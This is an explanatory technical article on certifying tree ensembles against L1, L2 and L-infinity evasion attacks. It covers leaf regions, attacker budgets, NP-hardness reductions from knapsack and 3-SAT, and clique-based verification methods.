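# Certifying tree-based models against L1 and L2 evasion attacks

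## What does it mean to certify a tree model against an L1, L2 or L-infinity attacker?

Decision trees predict by comparing one input feature at a time with a fixed threshold, and random forests and boosted ensembles combine many such trees. These models are common for tabular data, such as records of amounts, ages or packet counts. As with most classifiers, a small, well-chosen change to a record can flip the prediction. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget will flip the prediction for a given input. Most certificates for tree ensembles use the L-infinity norm, which limits the change to each feature separately. Under the L1 and L2 norms, the attacker has a single budget to divide among all the features, and proofs against such an attacker are harder to obtain.

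### Trees, ensembles and leaf regions

A decision tree consists of internal nodes, each holding a test such as "feature 1 is at most 10", and leaves, each holding a prediction. An input starts at the root, goes left at each node if it passes the test and right if it fails, and receives the prediction of the leaf it reaches. For example, a tree with two features might test $x_1 \le 10$ at the root. Inputs that fail this test get the label +1. Inputs that pass it go on to a second test, $x_2 \le 5$, and get −1 if they pass and +1 if they fail.

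This tree cuts the plane into three pieces: everything to the right of the line $x_1 = 10$, the upper left, and the lower left, which is the only piece labelled −1. Each piece is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, though some sides extend to infinity. The same holds for any tree that tests one feature at a time. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, describe how to find the box for each leaf. The root starts with a box that contains every possible input. Each test then splits the current box in two at its threshold, which shortens the interval for one feature and leaves the others unchanged. The box that reaches a leaf is called its leaf region and has the form $(l_1, r_1] \times \dots \times (l_d, r_d]$, where $d$ is the number of features. Trees that test several features at once would have slanted boundaries, but Chen, Wang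 and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, note that ensembles rarely use them because they take a lot of computation to build.

A tree ensemble with $K$ trees computes $F(x) = a\sum_{t=1}^{K} f_t(x)$, where $f_t(x)$ is the output of tree $t$. Random forests set $a = 1/K$ to average the outputs, though some versions take a majority vote instead. They grow their trees independently, each from a random sample of the training data. Boosted ensembles set $a = 1$ and grow their trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. With two classes, the sign of $F(x)$ gives the label. A stump is the smallest possible tree in an ensemble, with one split and two leaves. Security teams use such ensembles to detect malware, phishing and online fraud, among other things, according to Chen and colleagues. Neural networks have not displaced them.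 *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep networks often match boosted trees on tabular data but rarely beat them.

An ensemble's output is also constant on boxes. If we pick one leaf from each tree, the inputs that reach all of those leaves form the intersection of the leaves' boxes, which is itself a box. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) also relies on the input space dividing into finitely many boxes with one output each. But twenty trees with 16 leaves each allow about $10^{24}$ combinations of leaves, even if many of them contain no inputs. Listing the leaves of a single tree is easy, while the exact check for ensembles is NP-complete in general.

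### The attacker's budget

An evasion attack changes an input to a deployed model so that the model makes a wrong prediction. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraudster who alters the fields of a $200 payment sent from an Android phone until the fraud detector lets it through. To reason about all such attacks at once, one needs a limit on how much the attacker can alter the input. The difference between the altered input $x'$ and the original $x$ is $\delta = x' - x$. A norm measures the size of $\delta$ as a single number, and the radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the attacker is allowed. The inputs within this radius form a ball around $x$, which is round only in the L2 norm.

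| Norm | Size of the change | Ball with two features | Size of the change (−3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | at radius 1, a cross of two lines through $x$ | 2 |
| L1 | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | a diamond with its corners straight above, below and beside $x$ | 7 |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | a disc | 5 |
| L-infinity | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | a square with sides parallel to the axes | 4 |

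The last column is for the example tree. The input (13, 9) lies in the right-hand region and has the label +1. To get −1, an attacker has to move it into the lower-left region, where the nearest point is (10, 5), a change of −3 in one feature and −4 in the other. That point is nearest in all of these norms because the shortest way into a box is always to move each feature that lies outside its interval to the closer end and leave the rest unchanged. With a radius of 6, the attack succeeds under an L2 or L-infinity budget and fails under an L1 budget.

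Each budget describes a different sort of attacker. L0 suits someone who can rewrite a few features completely but cannot touch the others, such as a fraudster who fakes an employer and a device. L-infinity suits someone who can shift every feature a little, regardless of how many others they shift. L1 suits someone whose changes across all features must stay within a fixed total. L2 also limits the changes jointly, but counts concentrated changes more heavily: four units of change in one feature have an L2 size of 4, while one unit in each of four features has a size of 2. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, describe the resulting attacks similarly, from a few local changes under L0 to an even spread under L-infinity. They add that the L-infinity budget becomes trivial on yes/no features, because any flip has size 1.

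How well these norms model real attackers is debatable. Chen and colleagues object that a norm treats every feature and both directions of change alike. A spammer can buy new domain names more cheaply than new hosting, and it is easier to strip a signature from a piece of malware than to add one from Microsoft. Models usually store a categorical feature as a row of zeros with a single one, and *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that moving the one to another position produces a large, fixed L2 distance, however minor the switch may be in practice. L0 can instead understate a change. The literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) notes that going from "employed" to "unemployed" counts as a change of just 1.

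Kireev and colleagues propose replacing norms with the attacker's actual costs, in dollars where possible, summed over the features. For numeric features, an L1 budget can approximate this fairly closely. If every feature is rescaled so that a unit of change costs a dollar, the L1 radius is a spending limit. If increasing a feature costs a different amount from decreasing it, the defender can use the lower cost for both. This is a safe choice because, as Kireev and colleagues say of their own scheme, a defence that holds against an attacker with low costs also holds against one with higher costs.

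### The smallest evading change

Kantchelian and colleagues asked how large a change has to be before it flips a prediction. For a classifier $c$, an input $x$ and a distance $d$, the optimal evasion problem is to

$$\text{minimise } d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to } c(x') \neq c(x).$$

For the example tree and the input (13, 9), the answers are 7 in L1, 5 in L2 and 4 in L-infinity. For full ensembles, the three researchers wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and used a commercial solver on it.

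They tried this in 2016, when most work on evasion concerned neural networks and other models with usable gradients. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, with each of the 784 pixels as a feature between 0 and 1. Their boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees misclassified 0.25% of the 1,990 test images, and their random forest of 80 trees misclassified 0.20%. A neural network and a support vector machine did about as well, while two linear models misclassified 1.5%. They then took 100 images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would evade each model in each of the four norms. The tree ensembles were the least robust in every norm, and negligible L1 or L2 changes were enough to evade them.

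The ranking is less certain for the neural network and the support vector machine. The solver could not handle either model, so the researchers used search methods that find an evading change but do not guarantee that it is the smallest. Both models may therefore be easier to evade than the comparison suggests. The figures for the trees and the linear models are exact, and the trees also did worse than the linear models.

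Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to harden the boosted ensemble by adding images with up to 28 altered pixels in each of 1,000 training rounds, for a total of more than 11 million images. The new model appeared more robust to L0 attacks than any other in the study, but it was weaker than the original against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. The solver did not finish on the new model, so they reported the best attack it found within an hour. The losses are therefore more certain than the gain, because the attacks it found do work, but it may have missed smaller L0 attacks.

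These results are now ten years old and concern ordinary models on a toy task, but ordinary tree models are still vulnerable. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest was the most accurate of three intrusion detectors on clean data, but its accuracy collapsed at the smallest attack budget tested, 0.01. A budget ten times as large made little further difference. An attacker also doesn't need a copy of the target model. Djilani and colleagues built attacks on pretrained neural networks for tabular data and found that the attacks transferred to random forests and to XGBoost, a widely used boosting system.

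### The verification question

A defender often has no need of the exact smallest change. A bank may just want to know whether $50 worth of tampering could get a particular payment past its detector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, state this as a yes/no question about a model $F$, a correctly classified input $x$ with label $y$, and a radius $\varepsilon$:

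$$F(x + \delta) = y \quad \text{for all } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\,?$$

Let $r^*$ be the size, in the $L_p$ norm, of the smallest change that evades the model. The model is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ exactly when $r^* > \varepsilon$, so knowing $r^*$ settles the yes/no question for every radius. Conversely, a binary search that answers the yes/no question at each radius it tries can narrow down $r^*$. A proof of robustness at radius $\varepsilon$ gives a lower bound on $r^*$, and a successful attack gives an upper bound.

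A failed attack does neither, because an attack program tries only some of the inputs in the ball and may miss one that changes the model's prediction. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked random forests and XGBoost models on four security datasets, with L-infinity budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, and averaged each model's accuracy over the range of budgets. On a set of phishing addresses, XGBoost had an accuracy of 0.981 without any attack. Its average accuracy under the ZOO attack was 0.980, which looks like near-perfect robustness, but under Square Attack it was 0.362.

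The structure of the trees explains the difference. ZOO estimates slopes by changing a feature by a tiny amount and checking whether the output changes. Inside a box of constant output, the estimated slope is zero, so ZOO has no direction to follow. Square Attack makes larger random changes and keeps those that help. Giving ZOO more queries did not help on this dataset. Rajhans and Khawarev used only 300 test records and a single run, and did not check that the altered records could really occur, so 0.362 may overstate what a real phisher could achieve. Still, someone who ran only ZOO would have declared the model safe, and an attack stronger than Square Attack could exist.

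### Sound, complete and verified error

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that an input is safe. It is sound if it never calls an input safe when an attack exists, and complete if it proves every safe input safe. Neither property alone makes a verifier useful, since a program that always outputs "not proved" is sound and one that always outputs "safe" is complete. In practice, soundness is essential because without it a "safe" result is not a certificate. A sound but incomplete verifier only makes the model look less robust than it is.

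Suppose a model misclassifies 2 of 20 test inputs, and of the other 18, 13 are safe at the chosen radius and 5 are vulnerable to attack. A sound and complete verifier proves all 13 safe. The verified error is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong or the verifier cannot prove safe, which here is 7 out of 20, or 35%. The certified accuracy is the remaining 65%. A sound but incomplete verifier might prove only 12 of the 13 safe, giving a verified error of 40%. An attack that succeeds on 3 of the 5 vulnerable inputs gives an error of 25%, including the 2 misclassified inputs. The true value of 35% lies between these two estimates.

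The 2 misclassified inputs count as errors even if no attack can change their labels. Calzavara and colleagues call a model stable on an input if no allowed change alters its prediction, and robust if the prediction is also correct. A model that gives every input the same label is stable on all of them, including those it misclassifies.

An incomplete verifier can give nearly the same result as a complete one. On the task of telling 2s from 6s, with an ensemble of 20 trees and an L1 radius of 0.3, Wang and colleagues got a verified error of 8.60% from the complete MILP method and 8.80% from their own faster, incomplete verifier. The MILP method is complete only if the solver has time to finish. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, applied it to a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees, both trained to detect network attacks, and let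 the attacker disguise malicious traffic within an L-infinity budget. Across all runs, the solver found 55 genuine evasions and left 49 cases undecided, some because time ran out. Zaro therefore gives certified detection as a range. At the larger of two budgets, which lets an attacker multiply a typical feature by about five, it was between 98.8% and 99.3% for the forest and between 99.3% and 99.7% for XGBoost.

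Those figures are much better than the ones from 2016 or from Rajhans and Khawarev, and Zaro had not expected them. One likely reason, which Zaro did not test, is that the attacker could alter only 42 of the 82 features. Many of the trees' splits may depend on the others, such as the victim's replies and the protocol flags. The certificate does not cover an attacker who finds a way to influence those features.

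## Why is a shared budget harder to check than a separate limit on each feature?

A shared budget is easy to check when the model is a single tree, but harder when the model adds up the scores of several trees. The attacker then has to choose which trees to use the budget on, and a verifier has to rule out every possible choice. The difficulty depends on the norm and on the depth of the trees.

### One tree

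In a leaf region $(l_1, r_1] \times \dots \times (l_d, r_d]$, the point $z$ nearest to an input $x$ has the coordinates

$$z_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } l_i < x_i \le r_i \\ l_i & \text{if } x_i \le l_i \\ r_i & \text{if } x_i > r_i \end{cases}$$

and the distance from the input to the leaf region is $\|z - x\|_p$. This is the closer-end rule from the previous section, and Wang and colleagues prove it for every norm from L0 to L-infinity. It works because the box sets a separate condition for each feature, so the attacker can keep every single change $|z_i - x_i|$ to its minimum at the same time.

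The formula slightly understates how far an attacker coming from below must move, because the box excludes its lower ends and the attacker has to go just past $l_i$. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, correct this by adding the smallest step that the computer's number format allows. A verifier without this correction is still sound, but it loses some completeness at exact ties because it treats a few attacks that are just over budget as within it.

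A tree can be checked by measuring the distance from the input to every leaf with a wrong label and comparing the smallest distance with the radius. The tree from the previous section gives the label −1 only if $x_1 \le 10$ and $x_2 \le 5$, so the input (4, 3) has this label. The leaf with $x_1 > 10$ is 6 away and the leaf with $x_1 \le 10$ and $x_2 > 5$ is 2 away, so the smallest evading change is just over 2. This distance is the same in L1, L2 and L-infinity because only one feature changes.

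With $n$ leaves and $d$ features, the check takes about $n \times d$ steps. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduces this to about $n$ steps for L-infinity by updating the distance on the way down the tree. Each test changes the interval of one feature, so at most one term of the distance changes. The same method works for the sums in L1 and L2.

An L1 attacker must divide a budget between the features here, but choosing a leaf determines the change to every feature, and there are only $n$ leaves to try.

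### Sums of stumps

The simplest ensemble is a sum of stumps. Each stump looks at one feature, so one can collect the stumps by feature and write the score as

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j(x_j),$$

where $g_j$ is a step function of feature $j$ alone. If five stumps test the feature, $g_j$ has up to six levels. Suppose that the score is positive and that the class flips when it falls below 0. The verifier then needs the lowest score within the attacker's budget.

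Under an L-infinity budget, this splits into one small problem per feature:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} F(x + \delta) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \; \min_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} g_j(x_j + \delta_j).$$

The minimum and the sum can be swapped because changing one feature leaves the limits on the others unchanged. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) use this in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* to check stump ensembles exactly. For each feature, they sort the thresholds, move through the interval from $x_j - \varepsilon$ to $x_j + \varepsilon$ while keeping a running total, and record the lowest value it reaches. With $T$ stumps in all, the running time grows as $T \log T$, where the logarithm comes from the sorting.

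An L0 budget is just as manageable. An attacker who can change $k$ features will set each one to the value that lowers the score most, however far that is from the original. The verifier computes this largest drop for every feature, sorts the drops, and subtracts the $k$ largest from the score. Wang and colleagues report that this takes time on the order of $T + d \log d$. They ran the check on ensembles of 20 stumps trained for L-infinity robustness and let the attacker change one feature. The verified error was 4.50% for telling handwritten 1s from 5s and 26.43% for 2s and 6s. On a diabetes dataset it was 100%, meaning that the model either already misclassified each record or could be made to by changing a single field. Because the check is complete, these errors reflect real attacks rather than failures to prove robustness. The check averaged at most 0.012 seconds per input on every dataset.

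Under L1 and L2, the features compete. The attacker's changes have to satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} |\delta_j|^p \le \varepsilon^p$$

with $p = 1$ or $p = 2$, and whatever one feature uses up is gone for the rest.

For example, suppose a model has three features, all with the value 0, and one stump for each. The score is 8, and the class flips if it falls below 0. The first stump switches when its feature reaches 0.6, which lowers the score by 7. The other two switch when their features reach 0.5, and each lowers the score by 5. The three stumps have eight combinations of states, some of which differ only in swapping the second and third features.

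| Thresholds reached | Score | L1 size | L2 size | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| second or third | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first and one other | −4 | 1.1 | 0.781 | 0.6 |
| second and third | −2 | 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| all | −9 | 1.6 | 0.927 | 0.6 |

Reaching any single threshold does not flip the class. The smallest change that does reaches the second and third thresholds, and it measures 1.0 in L1, $\sqrt{0.5}$ (about 0.707) in L2, and 0.5 in L-infinity.

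At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, the verifier finds this attack by checking each feature separately. The first can't reach its threshold, the other two can, and the score drops to −2. At an L1 radius of 1.0, the same procedure gives a score the attacker can't reach. Each feature could reach its threshold if it had the whole budget, so the procedure adds up the three drops and gets −9, but moving all three features that far would use 1.6. To find which changes fit within the budget together, the verifier has to consider combinations of features. There are eight combinations for three features, and about $10^{236}$ for an image of 784 pixels with one threshold per pixel.

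A verifier would be unsound if it assumed that an attacker always crosses the thresholds that lower the score most per unit of budget. Under L1, the first threshold lowers the score by 11.7 per unit and the others by 10 each. At radius 1.0, an attacker following this rule crosses the first threshold and has 0.4 left, which is too little to cross another. The score stops at 1, although crossing the second and third thresholds instead would lower it further. Under L2, the amounts used are the squares 0.36, 0.25 and 0.25. The second and third thresholds then lower the score slightly more per unit than the first, and at radius $\sqrt{0.5}$ the rule happens to pick the right pair.

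The rule becomes sound if we imagine an attacker who can move a feature part of the way to a threshold and get the same fraction of the drop. At L1 radius 1.0, this attacker gets 7 from the first threshold and 4 from four fifths of the second, or 11 in total. A real attacker can never do better than that. But the imaginary attacker already reaches a drop of 8 at radius 0.7, so this method proves the input safe only up to 0.7, although it is safe at every radius below 1.0.

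If crossing each threshold used the same amount of the budget, as it does under L0, the attacker could sort the thresholds and choose those that lower the score most. If each crossing lowered the score by the same amount, the attacker could choose those that use the least budget. When both amounts vary, no sorting order always gives the best choice.

### From knapsack to stumps

A cleverer rule probably couldn't get around this if it had to be both fast and always right. The evidence comes from complexity theory, whose basic terms Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) explain for machine learning readers in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP contains the yes/no problems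 for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The usual way to show that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, which translates instances of a known NP-hard problem into instances of the new one.

Deciding whether an attack exists is in NP, because the attack itself is a short proof that one run of the model can check. Deciding whether an input is safe is the complementary problem, so it is in coNP, the class in which every "no" answer has a short proof. The literature on tree verification tends to call both problems NP-complete, but the distinction is relevant to certificates. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt, a coNP-complete verification problem includes safe inputs that have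 no short proof of safety under any method.

Wang and colleagues reduce the knapsack problem to the verification of stumps. There are $T$ items with weights $w_i$ and values $v_i$, all positive whole numbers, and the question is whether some selection weighs at most $C$ and is worth at least $D$. For L1, the translation gives each item a feature with the value 0 and a stump that lowers the score by $v_i$ once the feature reaches $w_i$:

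$$F(x) = D - \tfrac{1}{2} - \sum_{i=1}^{T} v_i\,[x_i \ge w_i],$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Each stump carries an equal part of the constant. The attacker's radius is $C$. At the original input the score is $D - \tfrac12$, which is positive.

If the knapsack problem has a solution, an attack can raise the features of the selected items to their thresholds. The L1 size of this attack is the items' total weight, which is at most $C$, and it lowers the score by at least $D$, to $-\tfrac12$ or less. Conversely, if an attack exists, the items whose thresholds it reaches solve the knapsack problem. Their total weight is at most the L1 size of the attack, and hence at most $C$. Their total value must exceed $D - \tfrac12$ for the score to be negative, and since values are whole numbers, it is at least $D$. A fast and exact verifier for stumps under L1 would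 therefore give a fast way to solve knapsack, which is NP-complete.

The example with three stumps is a knapsack problem too. Measured in tenths, the weights are 6, 5 and 5, and the capacity at radius 1.0 is 10. The values are 7, 5 and 5, and the target is 9, the smallest whole number above 8.

The half in the formula handles ties. In the version that Wang and colleagues printed, the constant is $D$, and a stump switches only when its feature goes above the threshold. A selection worth exactly $D$ then brings the score to 0 but not below it, and a selection that weighs exactly $C$ uses the whole budget to reach the thresholds, leaving none to cross them. Their theorem is right, but the construction needs this repair. For trees that send a value equal to the threshold to the left, as the tree in the previous section does, we can raise the radius to $C + \tfrac12$ instead. Crossing thresholds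 with a total weight of $C$ takes slightly more than $C$, which is within the new radius, while a total weight of $C + 1$ still exceeds it.

For L2 the costs are squares, so the thresholds become $\sqrt{w_i}$ and the radius $\sqrt{C}$. Most of these numbers are irrational, but a reduction has to write its result in finitely many digits. It can round them because no selection has a weight strictly between $C$ and $C + 1$. The reduction can round each threshold up so that its square exceeds $w_i$ by at most $1/(4T)$, and choose a radius whose square lies strictly between $C + \tfrac14$ and $C + 1$. A selection then fits within the radius exactly when it weighs at most $C$. Real models also store their thresholds with finitely many digits, so the rounded version is the one that applies to them.

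The construction also shows why the L-infinity and L0 norms avoid this difficulty. Neither attacker has to fit items of different weights into a shared budget. An L-infinity attacker with radius $C$ can take every item that weighs at most $C$, so it is enough to check each item once. An L0 attacker uses one unit of budget per item, whatever its weight, so it is enough to sort the items by value.

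Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues start from an even simpler problem, Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a given set of positive whole numbers add up to exactly $G$. Each number $s_i$ becomes a stump that raises the score by $s_i$ once its feature passes $s_i$, and the class flips at a score of $G$. The L1 radius is also $G$. The attacker must raise the score by at least $G$ while changing the features by at most $G$ in total, so the chosen numbers must add up to exactly $G$. To avoid ties, the $m$ features start at $1/(m+1)$ instead of 0. Each feature then needs slightly less change, which leaves enough room to pass the thresholds, but these reductions total less than 1, so the attacker still can't reach a sum of $G + 1$. All the thresholds raise the score by almost the same amount per unit of change, so ranking them by this ratio gives almost no guidance on which to cross.

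### Deeper trees and 3-SAT

With trees that test more than one feature, even the L-infinity check is NP-hard. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses can all be true at once. Each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or", as in "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". Each variable becomes a feature, with a value above 0.5 meaning "true", and each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables in turn. The example clause is false only on the path where $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false. The leaf at the end of that path outputs $-m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses, and all other leaves output 1.

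If an assignment makes every clause true, all $m$ trees output 1 and the score is $m$. If at least one clause is false, the score is at most $-m + (m - 1) = -1$. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive score exactly when the clauses have a solution.

The hardness result covers every norm because the argument so far does not use distance. The corresponding robustness question starts with all $n$ features at 0, so that every variable is false. If this input already satisfies the clauses, the problem is solved. Otherwise the score is negative, and an L-infinity radius of 1 lets the attacker set each feature to 0 or 1. So does an L1 radius of $n$, an L2 radius of $\sqrt{n}$, or an L0 budget of $n$ features. Even when the budget allows every combination of 0s and 1s, it is hard to decide whether an attack exists.

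The problem is hard because the trees share features. Setting $b$ to "false" helps the tree for the clause above but may hurt another tree that requires $b$ to be true, and fixing that tree through a different feature may hurt a third. Stumps can also conflict over a feature's value, but each conflict involves only that feature, and checking its sorted thresholds in order resolves it.

Under L-infinity, the problem is easy for trees of depth one but NP-hard for trees of depth two. Given a set of clauses with two variables each, we can build a tree for each clause that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, then subtract $k - \tfrac12$ from the total. The score is positive exactly when at least $k$ clauses are true. Deciding whether any assignment achieves this is MAX-2-SAT, which is NP-complete.

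Small trees therefore don't make an exact check tractable, but a small number of trees does. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies the smallest number of features that one must change to flip a prediction, which is the L0 version of the problem. For tree ensembles, this problem is NP-complete even if every tree has a constant size, but it becomes polynomial if the number of trees is small. Chen, Zhang and colleagues give a bound for L-infinity. With $K$ trees of at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, an exact check takes time of the order of $n^K$ or $(2Kn)^d$, whichever is less. For 20 trees with 16 leaves, the first number is about $10^{24}$, as in the previous section, but with only two features the second is about 410,000. The approach also works for L1 and L2, because every combination of leaves that some input can reach is a box,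 and the formula for the nearest point gives the distance to it. However, two-feature tabular data and three-tree ensembles are both rare.

### Two kinds of hardness

Knapsack and 3-SAT are both NP-complete, but knapsack is much milder, since it is hard only when its numbers are large. If the capacity is 100 and the weights are whole numbers, dynamic programming can solve it by considering the items one at a time and recording the greatest value achievable so far within each budget from 0 to 100. For 784 items, this takes a table of about 79,000 entries instead of a search through $10^{236}$ selections. A practical L1 and L2 verifier is based on the same method.

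Such an algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning its running time grows polynomially with the values of the numbers rather than with their number of digits. A thirty-digit capacity fits on one line, but the table would need about $10^{30}$ columns. The knapsack reduction therefore produces hard ensembles only if the thresholds have many digits and those digits affect the answer.

In practice, the L1 distances needed to cross the thresholds are seldom all multiples of a common step, so the verifier can round each one down to a multiple of some step $\nu$. This makes attacks look slightly smaller than they are, so a proof of safety still holds. The error is also limited. An attack on 20 stumps changes at most 20 features, so with a step of 0.001 its true L1 distance exceeds the rounded one by less than 0.02. If the rounded check finds an attack at radius 0.3, a real one exists at a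 radius below 0.32. The same method works for L2 with squared distances.

Rounding doesn't help with the ensembles from the 3-SAT reduction, because their numbers are already short. All their thresholds are 0.5, and their leaves output 1 or $-m$. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays hard when its numbers are small, and weakly NP-hard if small numbers make it tractable. Certifying sums of stumps under L1 and L2 is weakly NP-hard, and certifying sums of deeper trees is strongly NP-hard in every norm.

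Stumps and sums of trees also differ in how well one can approximate the smallest evading change. For stumps, the rounding argument gives an answer within any chosen margin, though smaller margins take longer to compute. For sums of trees, Artelt and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest change is NP-hard. The construction of Kantchelian and colleagues suggests why. Even an algorithm allowed to return a change up to ten times too large would have to find an input with a positive score, and finding any such input is what makes the problem hard.

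Verifiers for ordinary ensembles under L1 and L2 attacks must track both which leaves are compatible and how much of the shared budget each combination uses.

### What NP-completeness leaves open

Papers on tree verification often claim more than these results support. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, for instance, write that the MILP method "takes exponential time". This is a reasonable description of what can happen to a solver in the worst case, but it does not follow that the verification problem itself requires exponential time. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem. The best algorithm could still take a time like $n^{\log n}$, which grows faster than every polynomial but far more slowly than $2^n$.

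Researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis to strengthen "not polynomial" to "exponential". It held that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ time. Since the reduction of Kantchelian and colleagues turns $n$ variables into $n$ features, the hypothesis would have meant that checking tree ensembles exactly takes exponential time in the number of features.

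The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT that runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. An internal Claude model had independently found another algorithm, which appears in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The gain is tiny at any realistic size. With a million variables, the exponent is still about 97% of $n$, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the hidden constant.

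This removes the main argument that exact checking of tree ensembles must take exponential time, but it does not provide a faster verifier. Fortnow points out that statements derived from the hypothesis may still be true. To use the new algorithms, one would have to translate the verification problem into 3-SAT without adding many variables. The sum of the trees' scores makes this difficult, since encoding arithmetic in clauses usually takes extra variables. Fortnow writes that nothing has changed for Subset Sum, the problem behind the L1 result for stumps. Its translation into 3-SAT needs too many new variables, and the best algorithms still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$ numbers. Whether P equals NP also remains open. If they are equal, all the exact checks in this section are possible in polynomial time.

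NP-completeness describes the worst ensembles anyone could construct, and training isn't designed to produce those. Kantchelian and colleagues, who proved the result, note that ensembles produced by common learning methods may be easy to evade in practice. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the exact MILP method took only 0.017 to 0.11 seconds per input for L1 attacks on 20 stumps, a very small model, even though the problem is NP-complete. For a 200-tree ensemble that classifies handwritten digits, Chen, Zhang and colleagues report around ten minutes per image, even under L-infinity.

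The result also does not cover every restricted class of ensembles, as Calzavara and colleagues stress. They propose large-spread ensembles, whose thresholds are so far apart that an attacker can use each feature against only one tree. This rules out the conflicts that the 3-SAT reduction depends on, and Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues show that the L-infinity check takes linear time for large-spread boosted ensembles. The knapsack problem remains under L1 and L2, because the stumps in their Subset Sum reduction each use a different feature and so already meet the large-spread condition.

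## Why do many tree verifiers accept only L-infinity budgets?

Both the leaf regions of a tree and the set of inputs that an L-infinity attacker can reach are boxes, so a verifier can handle them with the same few operations. The corresponding sets for L1 and L2 attackers are a diamond and a disc, and a shortcut that works for boxes fails for them. The fix is fairly simple, though, so geometry only partly explains why many verifiers don't support L1 and L2 budgets.

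### Boxes that overlap in pairs

An L-infinity attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can move an input $x$ to any point of

$$[x_1 - \varepsilon,\, x_1 + \varepsilon] \times \dots \times [x_d - \varepsilon,\, x_d + \varepsilon].$$

A verifier can treat the attacker's L-infinity box like a leaf region of one extra tree. An attack exists if one can pick a leaf from each tree so that the summed scores give the wrong label and the leaf regions and the box all have a point in common.

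A point shared by several boxes is easy to detect, because boxes always have a point in common if every two of them overlap. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove this one feature at a time, treating each box as an interval on that feature. For example, every two of the intervals (0, 5], (3, 8] and (4, 9] overlap. Their largest lower end is 4, their smallest upper end is 5, and all three contain (4, 5]. In general, the interval with the largest lower end overlaps the one with the smallest upper end, so the largest lower end is below the smallest upper end, and every interval contains the values between them. Repeating this for each feature gives the coordinates of a common point. The coordinates can be chosen separately because each side of a box constrains only one feature.

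If every two axis-aligned boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a point, in any number of dimensions. Most shapes lack this property. For example, three planks laid in a triangle overlap at the corners, but no point lies under all three. For convex shapes in $d$ dimensions, Helly's theorem guarantees a common point only if every $d+1$ of the shapes have one.

### The clique method

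Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a verifier on this property. It first computes the leaf regions and discards every leaf that the attacker's box does not touch. The remaining leaves become the vertices of a graph, with an edge between two leaves if their regions overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so edges join only leaves of different trees.

A clique is a set of vertices all joined to one another. With $K$ trees, a clique of $K$ vertices contains exactly one leaf from each tree. By the common-point property, some input within the budget reaches all of these leaves. Conversely, every input within the budget reaches one leaf per tree, and those leaves form a clique. The model is therefore robust exactly when no clique of size $K$ has a total score with the wrong sign. The verifier uses the budget only in the first step.

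The method lists the cliques by working through the trees in order. It pairs each leaf of the first tree with every leaf of the second that it overlaps, and replaces each pair with a merged vertex whose region is the intersection of the two leaves' boxes. It then pairs the merged vertices with the leaves of the third tree in the same way, and so on. An intersection of boxes is a box, so every stage uses the same overlap test.

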